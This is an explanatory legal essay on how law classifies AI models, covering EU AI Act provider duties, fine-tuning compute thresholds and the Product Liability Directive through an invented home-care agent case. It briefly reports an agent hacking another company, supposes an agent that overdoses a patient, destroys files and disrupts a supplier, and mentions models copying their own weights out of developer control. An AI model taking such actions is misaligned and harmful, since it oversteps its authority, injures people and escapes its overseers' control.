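# How the law classifies AI models: component, product, platform or actor

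## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what a legal label decides

An AI model is a trained computer network that one company typically produces and many others build into their own products and services. The law has no single category for AI models. The same model may count as a component under one statute, a product under another, an item that needs an export licence under a third and part of a weapon under a fourth. Each classification makes different people responsible when the model contributes to harm. The question of classification has become more urgent with AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an agent that had hacked into another company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

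### Model, system and agent

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for governments, training software adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The company that trains the model is its developer. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model is in practice a very large file of numbers that its owner can copy, license, ship or keep private.

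An AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing by itself. Someone has to add an interface, instructions and connections to other software to make a working application, which is called an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window and access to the web.

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most official definitions to texts of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which changed its definition of "model" between 2019 and 2024. They propose limiting the term to the trained weights and the architecture, which specifies how to apply those weights to an input. Under this definition,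 the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) is outside the model, and so is a database that the system consults while it runs. A filter that blocks harmful requests could fall on either side, depending on whether it contains trained weights of its own. The proposal is not law, and many companies sell a model together with its filters and call the whole bundle a "model".

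An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts with little step-by-step direction. It differs from ordinary software in that the user still sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and may change them along the way or recruit other AI systems to help (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of law and technical practice, reports that such systems have no widely adopted, binding legal definition.

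The word "agent" can also mislead lawyers, who have long used it for a person who acts on behalf of another, such as a broker who signs a contract for a client. An AI agent does not become a legal agent merely because engineers chose the same word or because it has a valid login. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act.

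### Changing a model and handing it on

Most companies adapt an existing large model instead of training one from scratch. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images or care records. A company that builds a model into its own product or service is an integrator, whether or not it fine-tunes the model. Under the test that Sun and colleagues propose, fine-tuning alters the model itself, because it changes the weights or attaches a small set of extra weights to them, while a new system prompt alters only the system.

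Engineers measure the computing used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total can be a poor measure of how far an integrator has made the model its own. Sun and colleagues note that a light round of fine-tuning can disable a model's safety guardrails, while a much heavier one may change its behaviour rather little.

A developer can keep its model's weights on servers it controls and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Or it can release the weights, either to one customer under a licence or to everyone as a public download. With an API, the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. It cannot reliably do any of this after releasing the weights, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model without asking. *Beyond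 the Binary* (2026), a report on when to release weights, proposes tying the decision to evidence of safety for reasons like this.

After the integrator comes the deployer, the organisation or person that puts the finished system to use, and then the people it affects. (Usage varies. Reed and colleagues call the company in the middle the "deployer" and the one at the end the "user".) This chain is awkward because knowledge and control are split among the parties. The developer knows how the model fails but not what customers will do with it. The integrator chooses the setting where harm can occur, often with less technical skill than the developer. The deployer understands its own work best but may never have heard of a weakness in the developer's model.

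With older, single-purpose AI the gap was smaller, because developer and customer often built the system together and could both foresee what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) links the wider gap in general-purpose models to a reluctance to hold their makers liable for downstream harm. The drawback is that some risks are easier to reduce once, in the model, than separately in every product that contains it, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues about leaks of sensitive training data.

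### Four labels

A component is a thing or digital service that someone builds into a product or connects with it. A product is the finished article that reaches a buyer. The same object can be both, depending on whose sale is in question. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case, a car's wooden wheel collapsed and the driver was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and fitted it to the car, so the wheel was a component of Buick's product but the finished product of the firm that made it.

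A platform carries or hosts what other people supply, so the law often holds it less responsible for that material. A telephone company that connects a fraudster's call is a platform in this sense because it carries the lie but did not make it up and does not listen to every conversation.

An actor is an entity whose conduct courts judge in its own right, a treatment that goes with legal personhood. If a nurse misreads a chart and injects the wrong drug, the nurse is an actor and the syringe is not, because courts ask whether the nurse behaved reasonably. The hospital may also have to pay as the nurse's employer, but the claim starts from what the nurse did.

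### What follows from a label

Attaching a label settles who must answer, to whom, from what moment and for which losses.

The maker of a defective product may face strict liability, which means the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American courts kept physicians, accountants and architects outside strict liability because their clients pay for human judgement. Someone suing them must prove fault. AI does not fit neatly into either category, product or professional service. Pirvan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that an AI system's results depend on its data, its setting and the skill of the people who run it, which makes it more like a service than a mass-produced article.

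More than one company may be liable for harm from the same product. *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a maritime case that Sharkey discusses at length, concerned turbines that left the factory as bare metal. Asbestos gaskets from another manufacturer were added later and exposed workers to asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn about the danger, although it had not supplied the asbestos.

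*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a standard argument from the economics of accidents to explain why it matters who is liable. The argument is that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will spend too little on reducing it. In the book's example, a human supervisor approves an agent's last step and takes the blame, while the designer of the faulty memory behind that step takes none.

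*MacPherson* is famous for changing the second matter, to whom a company answers. Before it, as Sharkey recounts, only the dealership that had a contract with the car maker could sue it over a defective car. Afterwards the driver could too, and so could a pedestrian. Contracts are still important between businesses, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, expect them to be the most important legal framework for liability in most commercial AI supply chains. An injured stranger cannot enforce a contract between developer and integrator, but the contract does not by itself take away any other claim the stranger has. It can decide which company bears the final cost after one of them has paid. Under some laws a company answers to a regulator or licensing office rather than a victim, and a breach may lead to a fine without any compensation for the injured person.

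Legal rules differ just as much in when they apply. A drug regulator examines a medicine before anyone may sell it, whereas a patient sues after being harmed. Many European rules take effect when a product, system or model is placed on the market, which means it is first supplied in the EU in the course of a business. Other duties continue after the sale. For example, American law can require a seller who later learns of a serious danger to warn about it. The date of sale is an unreliable reference point for software. Bengio and colleagues describe developers improving their systems after release through further fine-tuning and new sources of data, so the version that causes harm may not be the one anyone bought or tested.

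Product liability typically covers injury and property damage. Money lost without either is called pure economic loss, and many legal systems restrict compensation for it. If a digger cuts a power cable and a nearby factory stands idle for a day but none of its machines are damaged, the factory's lost profit, which can easily exceed the cost of the cable, is pure economic loss.

### The home-care agent

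An invented case allows the laws to be compared on the same facts. A developer trains a general model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An integrator fine-tunes it with 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the original compute. The integrator then connects the fine-tuned model to a medicine dispenser and an ordering account, and sells the system under its own brand as a home-care agent. A care company deploys the agent in a patient's home.

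The agent then gives the patient a wrong dose. It also destroys the patient's private files, buys things nobody wanted and disrupts a supplier's computers, causing the supplier to lose business.

| What the agent does | What is lost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong dose | The patient's health | €120,000 |
| Destroys the patient's private files | Data, at the cost of restoring it | €2,000 |
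| Makes unwanted purchases | Money spent | €15,000 |
| Disrupts a supplier's computers | The supplier's business | €900,000 |
| Total | | €1,037,000 |

The injury is the most serious of the four harms, but it accounts for less than an eighth of the total loss, and almost 87 per cent of the total falls on a business. A law that covers only injured people could work perfectly here and still leave the business to bear most of the loss.

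Two variants involve laws that have little to do with compensation. In one, the integrator ships the household dispenser abroad with the model's weights stored on it. In the other, a defence contractor builds the model into a tool that ranks military targets. The developer's weights are the same in all three cases.

### The order of work

Anyone classifying a model should begin by identifying who trained it, who changed the weights, who wrote the instructions and connected the tools, whose brand it carries, who put it to use and who was harmed. Specific acts are a better guide to this than job titles. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built it on another company's language model and argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in that model. According to Sun and colleagues,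 the court looked instead at what the pair had done, including their changes to the system prompt and their safety settings. They have appealed. In the home-care case, the equivalent evidence would include the dosing instructions, the limits on the ordering account and the record of what the fine-tuning changed.

The next question is who controls updates. If the developer hosts the fine-tuned model and sells access to it, the developer may be able to change the dispenser's behaviour overnight. If it handed over the weights, the integrator has that power, or nobody does once a device works offline. The care company may control only whether to install a new version. These facts are worth recording early, with dates and version numbers, because they are hard to reconstruct after an accident.

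Each law should be applied only after that, separately and with its own definitions. The results can differ widely, as they did for Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faceprints but not its recognition algorithm, so the company could keep selling the algorithm without the database. Authorities in Europe, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview could not continue there. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, with the unclear line between model and system adding to the confusion. The home-care agent also has to be analyzed separately under each law. If an export office lists the agent's weights as a controlled item, that does not decide whether they are a product for the purposes of the patient's claim. A contract that calls the developer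 a mere platform does not bind the court that hears the claim.

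## Finding the responsible provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, works much like product-safety law. Companies that supply AI in the European Union must meet requirements before and after they sell it, and public authorities can fine those that fail. The heaviest duties fall on the provider. The Act uses "provider" for both the supplier of a general-purpose AI model and the supplier of an AI system. Their duties are quite different, so it always helps to say which kind of provider is meant. The home-care case has two providers. To identify them, we need to establish whether each item is a model or a system, who placed it on the market, whether the system is high-risk, and whether a later company has taken over the provider's role.

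### Model or system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components to it.

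Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different systems. The Act's rules on models do not cover models that do only one thing, but a system that contains one may still have to meet the rules on systems.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a proxy. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only an indicator, so a versatile model below it can still be general-purpose,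 while a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The developer's model in the home-care case, at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is 600 times over the indicator. The home-care agent is a system.

### Who placed it on the market

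The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. The company can be based anywhere, because Article 2 also covers providers in third countries. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that article with the latest amendments. A company that commissions a model from another company and markets it is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. A model can also reach the market through an API, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines or a phone app.

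The developer in the home-care case places its model on the market as soon as it supplies the model to an integrator in the EU. The integrator then places the agent on the market under its own brand and becomes the provider of the system.

The answer is less obvious if the two companies deal with each other outside the EU. Suppose an American developer licenses the model to an American integrator, which sells the dispenser in Germany. In the European Commission's view, the model enters the EU market with the dispenser, and the developer is the model's provider even though it sold nothing in Europe. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use in systems meant for the EU. If the integrator sells the dispenser in Germany anyway, the integrator becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

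The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. But when a developer excludes the EU market, the duties pass to the integrator, which did not train the model. The integrator would have to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen, and assess the risks of a model whose development it knows only from the outside. For an integrator that plans to sell in Europe, a territorial clause in the developer's licence is therefore one of the first things to look for.

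### Whether the system is high-risk

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 identifies in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as recruitment, education, credit, biometrics and policing. Handing out medicine in a private home is not obviously one of the listed uses. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU safety law in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the law on medical devices. A machine that calculates and delivers doses is probably a medical device that needs such an assessment, in which case the home-care agent is high-risk.

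In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer count, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever its provider calls it. The integrator might argue that the agent merely saves the patient some trouble. That argument might work for the ordering function on its own, but not for the dosing function.

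The applicable rules also depend on the type of product. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. So a factory robot arm and a medicine dispenser could contain the same model but fall under different rules.

For both Annex III uses and safety functions, much depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers of general tools may be tempted to leave this purpose vague. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, draft Commission guidance from May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose would then include those uses.

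### When another company takes over

Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the care company had bought a general office assistant and set it to calculate doses, the care company would be the provider, with all of a provider's duties. In the actual example, the integrator designed and sold the agent for dosing, so the care company remains a deployer as long as it uses the agent as supplied.

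When the provider role passes to someone else, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system but must still help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of the office assistant could therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and the care company would have to prove the safety of a system it did not build.

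The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), make human oversight possible and keep monitoring it after sale. The deployer, which has fewer duties, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. In the home-care case, the care company would have to appoint someone able to notice a wrong dose and stop the machine, while the integrator would have to show that the dosing software is sound.

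### What the developer owes

An integrator needs information about the model inside a system to assess that system properly, so Article 53 requires the model's developer to prepare documentation for integrators and offer it without waiting for a request. According to a European Commission FAQ, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and input and output formats, the tools and infrastructure needed for integration, and the type, origin and preparation of its training data. The developer must keep a separate technical file for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises models. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

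Developers that release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence can skip both sets of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act uses this term for a risk that comes from the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer in the home-care case used six times that much compute. The Omnibus did not change the threshold, but the Commission can adjust it and had planned a review of compute thresholds for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

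A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the compute threshold, which may be before training finishes. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the compute suggests, but not by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its servers against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents. The Commission interprets the reporting duty to include incidents in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

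Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how Commitment 8, on "responsibility allocation", divides work inside the developer. Someone must oversee systemic risk, someone must own it, others must support and monitor that work, and others must provide assurance that it is adequate. This could help a regulator find out who at the developer approved a risky release. It does not make anyone at the developer responsible for the integrator's dosing instructions, so it does not help an injured person choose between developer and integrator.

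This documentation is unlikely to deal with medicine doses, because a developer writes it for every integrator. Article 25(4) fills some of that gap. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something built into the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council added "AI model" to the list of supplies, so nobody can argue that models are excluded because they are neither components nor services. They also made breaches punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

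Suppliers of free and open-source general-purpose models need such an agreement, although suppliers of other free and open-source tools do not. This requirement seems hard to apply to public downloads, because the developer may never learn that an integrator exists.

The written agreement is the closest the Act comes to treating a model as a component. The developer is responsible to the integrator for the help it promised, and the integrator is responsible to the authorities for the finished system.

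### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

Article 25 can transfer responsibility for a system. The Act has no matching article for models, although according to recital 97, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one. The European Commission accepts that not every change should have this effect. Its basic test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as an indicator, so a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

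The modifier may not know the original figure, perhaps because the developer has not disclosed it. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| What is known about the original model | Compute above which a modifier becomes a model provider | The integrator's 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP as a share of that |
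|---|---|---|
| Trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 0.015% |
| Compute unknown, has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.09% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 9% |

The integrator used one twenty-thousandth of the original compute, which is far below the threshold in every row. It is the provider of a system but not of a model.

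The fallback can increase customers' duties when a developer keeps its training compute secret. For this model, the true threshold is six times the fallback, so a company that spent 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on fine-tuning would become a model provider only if it could not find out the original compute.

A modifier that counts as a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is treated as having it too, and the modifier takes on the Article 55 duties.

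These rules apply only when someone acting independently of the original developer modifies the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that a developer's own fine-tuning could create a new model under the draft. In the final version, fine-tuning by the developer or on its behalf never does. Who the provider is therefore depends on whose fine-tuning it was, which is unclear when an integrator supplies the data and the developer's servers do the training through an API. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the developer kept the weights, it might also be the provider of the fine-tuned dosing model, which would count as a later version of its own model.

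#### Is a third the right line?

An obvious objection is that the compute used to modify a model doesn't measure the modification's effect. Sun and colleagues observed that light fine-tuning can disable a model's safety guardrails. To become a model provider, the home-care integrator would need to use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to modify the model, twice the amount at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk. Hardly any company that adapts a frontier model will come near this. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

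The Commission gives several reasons for the rule. It expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators and later integrators need new documentation. Such a modification probably also involves a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a data summary worthwhile. The original developer also cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Training a large model on a set of new examples therefore takes more compute than training a small one on the same set, and a fixed threshold would treat the two unequally. The Commission adds in its FAQ that most companies should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

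These are good reasons for a rule about documentation, because a company that has added a few thousand care records to an enormous training set has little to tell the public about copyright. They are weaker reasons for a rule about safety.

The point about foreseeability partly answers the objection. If the modifier is responsible for large modifications because the developer cannot foresee them, the developer should consider foreseeable small modifications in its risk assessment, including the chance that one will remove the guardrails. The provider of the system is responsible for the home-care integrator's specific change to dosing behaviour. The one-third rule does little harm here as long as the duties for high-risk systems are in force to cover modifications below its threshold.

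The harder case is someone who removes the guardrails from a downloaded model and republishes the weights without building a system. The basic test, a significant change in systemic risk, might make that person a provider. But the guidelines expressly allow exceptions to the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP indicator in both directions and mention none for the one-third rule, and the FAQ describes crossing the one-third threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ that links the shift in duties to operational control as well as the extent of the modification. Until the Court of Justice rules, someone who makes a small but dangerous change can credibly argue that the model duties belong only to the original developer.

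### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to systems under the Annex I product laws from 2 August 2028. These sections contain the classification rules, the provider and deployer duties and Article 25. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for models or most of the transparency rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

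| Duty | Who has it in the home-care case | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | Integrator and care company | February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for the model | Developer | August 2025 |
| Testing, security and incident reports for systemic risk | Developer | August 2025 |
| Designing the agent to disclose that it is AI | Integrator | August 2026 |
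| High-risk duties and human oversight | Integrator and care company | August 2028 |
| Written agreement on the model | Developer and integrator | August 2028 |

If the developer first placed its model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

If the wrong dose seriously harms the patient this month, the developer may have to report the case to the AI Office, because the European Commission considers that a developer's reporting duty covers a model malfunction that leads even indirectly to serious harm to health. The integrator, which wrote the dosing instructions, does not yet have a matching duty under the Act, although medical-device law may impose one.

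For some products the delay could become permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. An integrator that sells a single dispenser before August 2028 could therefore keep selling identical ones for years without complying. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Frequent software updates may bring many agents under the rules, but which updates count as significant design changes will be open to dispute.

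#### Who enforces it

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including where in the EU the incidents had effects and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

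National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office supervises a system when the same corporate group supplies both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise a same-group system if it is in an Annex I product, such as a medical device. They would supervise the home-care agent either way. Many countries have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

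#### Guidance on agents

The Act was drafted without a separate category for agents, and EU bodies have dealt with them piecemeal. The most concrete rule is in the Commission's final transparency guidelines of July 2026. Mayer Brown reports that an agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts, by default, wherever it is reasonably likely to meet people. When the home-care agent contacts a clerk at the supplier, it should tell the clerk that it is AI and whom it is ordering for. That would help the supplier find the right company after an accident, but it doesn't settle who is liable.

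The Omnibus also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, where agents share a code with other emerging technologies. Uuk notes that on 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed whether to make agents one of its work streams.

### What the Act leaves out

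The high-risk rules depend on someone having decided what a system is for, but a general agent may do something no one specified. Suppose a provider sells an office agent and excludes medical uses in its terms. A man asks the agent to "sort out Mum's prescriptions", and it finds the online controls for her medicine dispenser and changes the dose. The draft guidance on vague purposes does not cover this case, because the provider excluded medical uses. The son has no deployer duties, since the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Article 25 would make him a new provider if he had changed the system's purpose, but he gave an everyday instruction and the agent chose how to carry it out.

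The EU has already written a rule that does not depend on a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this, if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk have no similar test for what a general agent might foreseeably do.

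The Act may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. However, the European Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if it is part of a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A developer is probably covered if it uses an unreleased model to decide customers' complaints, but probably not if it uses the model only to design its next one. The answer is less clear for a model that writes part of the code for public products, because the guidelines do not explain "essential".

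This uncertainty affects the most demanding duties. The Commission expects developers to manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run, but a company that never intends to release a model can argue that it is not a provider and has no duties under Article 55, even though its model might be more capable than any on the market.

The Act also excludes AI made and used solely for scientific research, and the testing of models and systems before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It can therefore be hard to tell whether the Act covers harm during a developer's own tests. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including the defence contractor's targeting tool, are outside the Act whoever makes them. Because this exclusion depends on use, the developer still has its duties for the same model on the civilian market.

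Finally, the Act does not compensate anyone, so it would not recover the money lost in the home-care case. The patient can complain to an authority, and an integrator can complain to the AI Office that a developer has failed in its duties, but a complaint can lead only to an investigation, an order or a fine. The fines that the AI Office imposes over AI systems go into the EU budget.

Anyone who wants compensation has to claim it under another law, where a breach of the Act's safety rules may serve as evidence. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so the home-care integrator could still count as the manufacturer of a model under that law, even though it is not the provider of one under the Act.

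## Claiming compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive

A patient given a wrong dose can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability on manufacturers and replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear. The adopted text begins with 64 recitals. These create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and several of the most important points for AI appear only in them.

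Only human beings and those who take over their claims, such as heirs or health insurers, can claim compensation. They have to show that there is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused a type of damage listed in the directive. To claim from the model's developer as well as the integrator, they also have to show that the model is a component.

### Start date and national laws

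The directive covers products placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive continued only for products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026.

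A home-care agent sold in November 2026 therefore falls under the old rules at first. Under recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied on the day it is substantially modified, whether by a software update or by an AI system's continuous learning. A 2027 update that gave the agent a new and riskier function would arguably bring it under the new directive.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, so an injured person normally can't sue a company under the directive alone. Germany's government sent its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in February. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* on the Bundestag's website, announced the vote for 8 October, and a press release the next day, *Umfassende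 Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed. The new German rules apply to apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

Austria looks certain to be late. According to parliamentary records cited in *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and the government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. People hurt in Austria by a product sold after the deadline may have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, or claim against the state for the delay. Claimants in the other 25 countries will need to check the national official journal. The national laws should not differ much, because Article 3 forbids stricter or milder rules unless the directive permits them.

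### Software is a product, information is not

Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing and also covers software. Software counts whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. Both the dispenser and the home-care agent that runs it are therefore products, since the dispenser is a physical object and the agent is software.

Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of media files and e-books or "mere source code". The exclusion follows the *Krone* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) expected AI companies to use the same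 argument about the output of their models.

That argument is weak when an agent's output opens a valve. According to recital 13, the directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution", as it does here. If the agent only displayed a dose for a nurse to read, the developer would have a better, though not overwhelming, case. A dosing calculator that miscalculates looks more like a faulty instrument than a bad newspaper column. The courts will have to draw a line somewhere between the calculator and a chatbot that repeats folk remedies, with little help from the directive.

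The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else make it, or puts a name or trademark on it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer. The home-care integrator meets every part of the definition, and providers of AI systems under the AI Act are also manufacturers (recital 13). The care company neither built nor branded the agent, so the patient would need another legal basis to sue the company.

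If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has authorised in writing to carry out specified tasks. The AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, and a firm that accepts the role expecting only paperwork may be sued. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the company that stores and ships the goods can be liable. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable only if none of these parties can be found in the EU and they fail to name a supplier within a month.

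### Whether a model is a component

A component is any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. The definition includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Other services are outside the directive. Examples of related services in recital 17 include live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other products.

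If the developer hands over the weights and the integrator stores them in the dispenser, the model is almost certainly a component, because it is an intangible item inside a product. Its status is less settled if the integrator uses it through an API, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer may know nothing about the dispenser. Recital 13 mentions the providers of AI systems but not the developers of models. No court has ruled on the point, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

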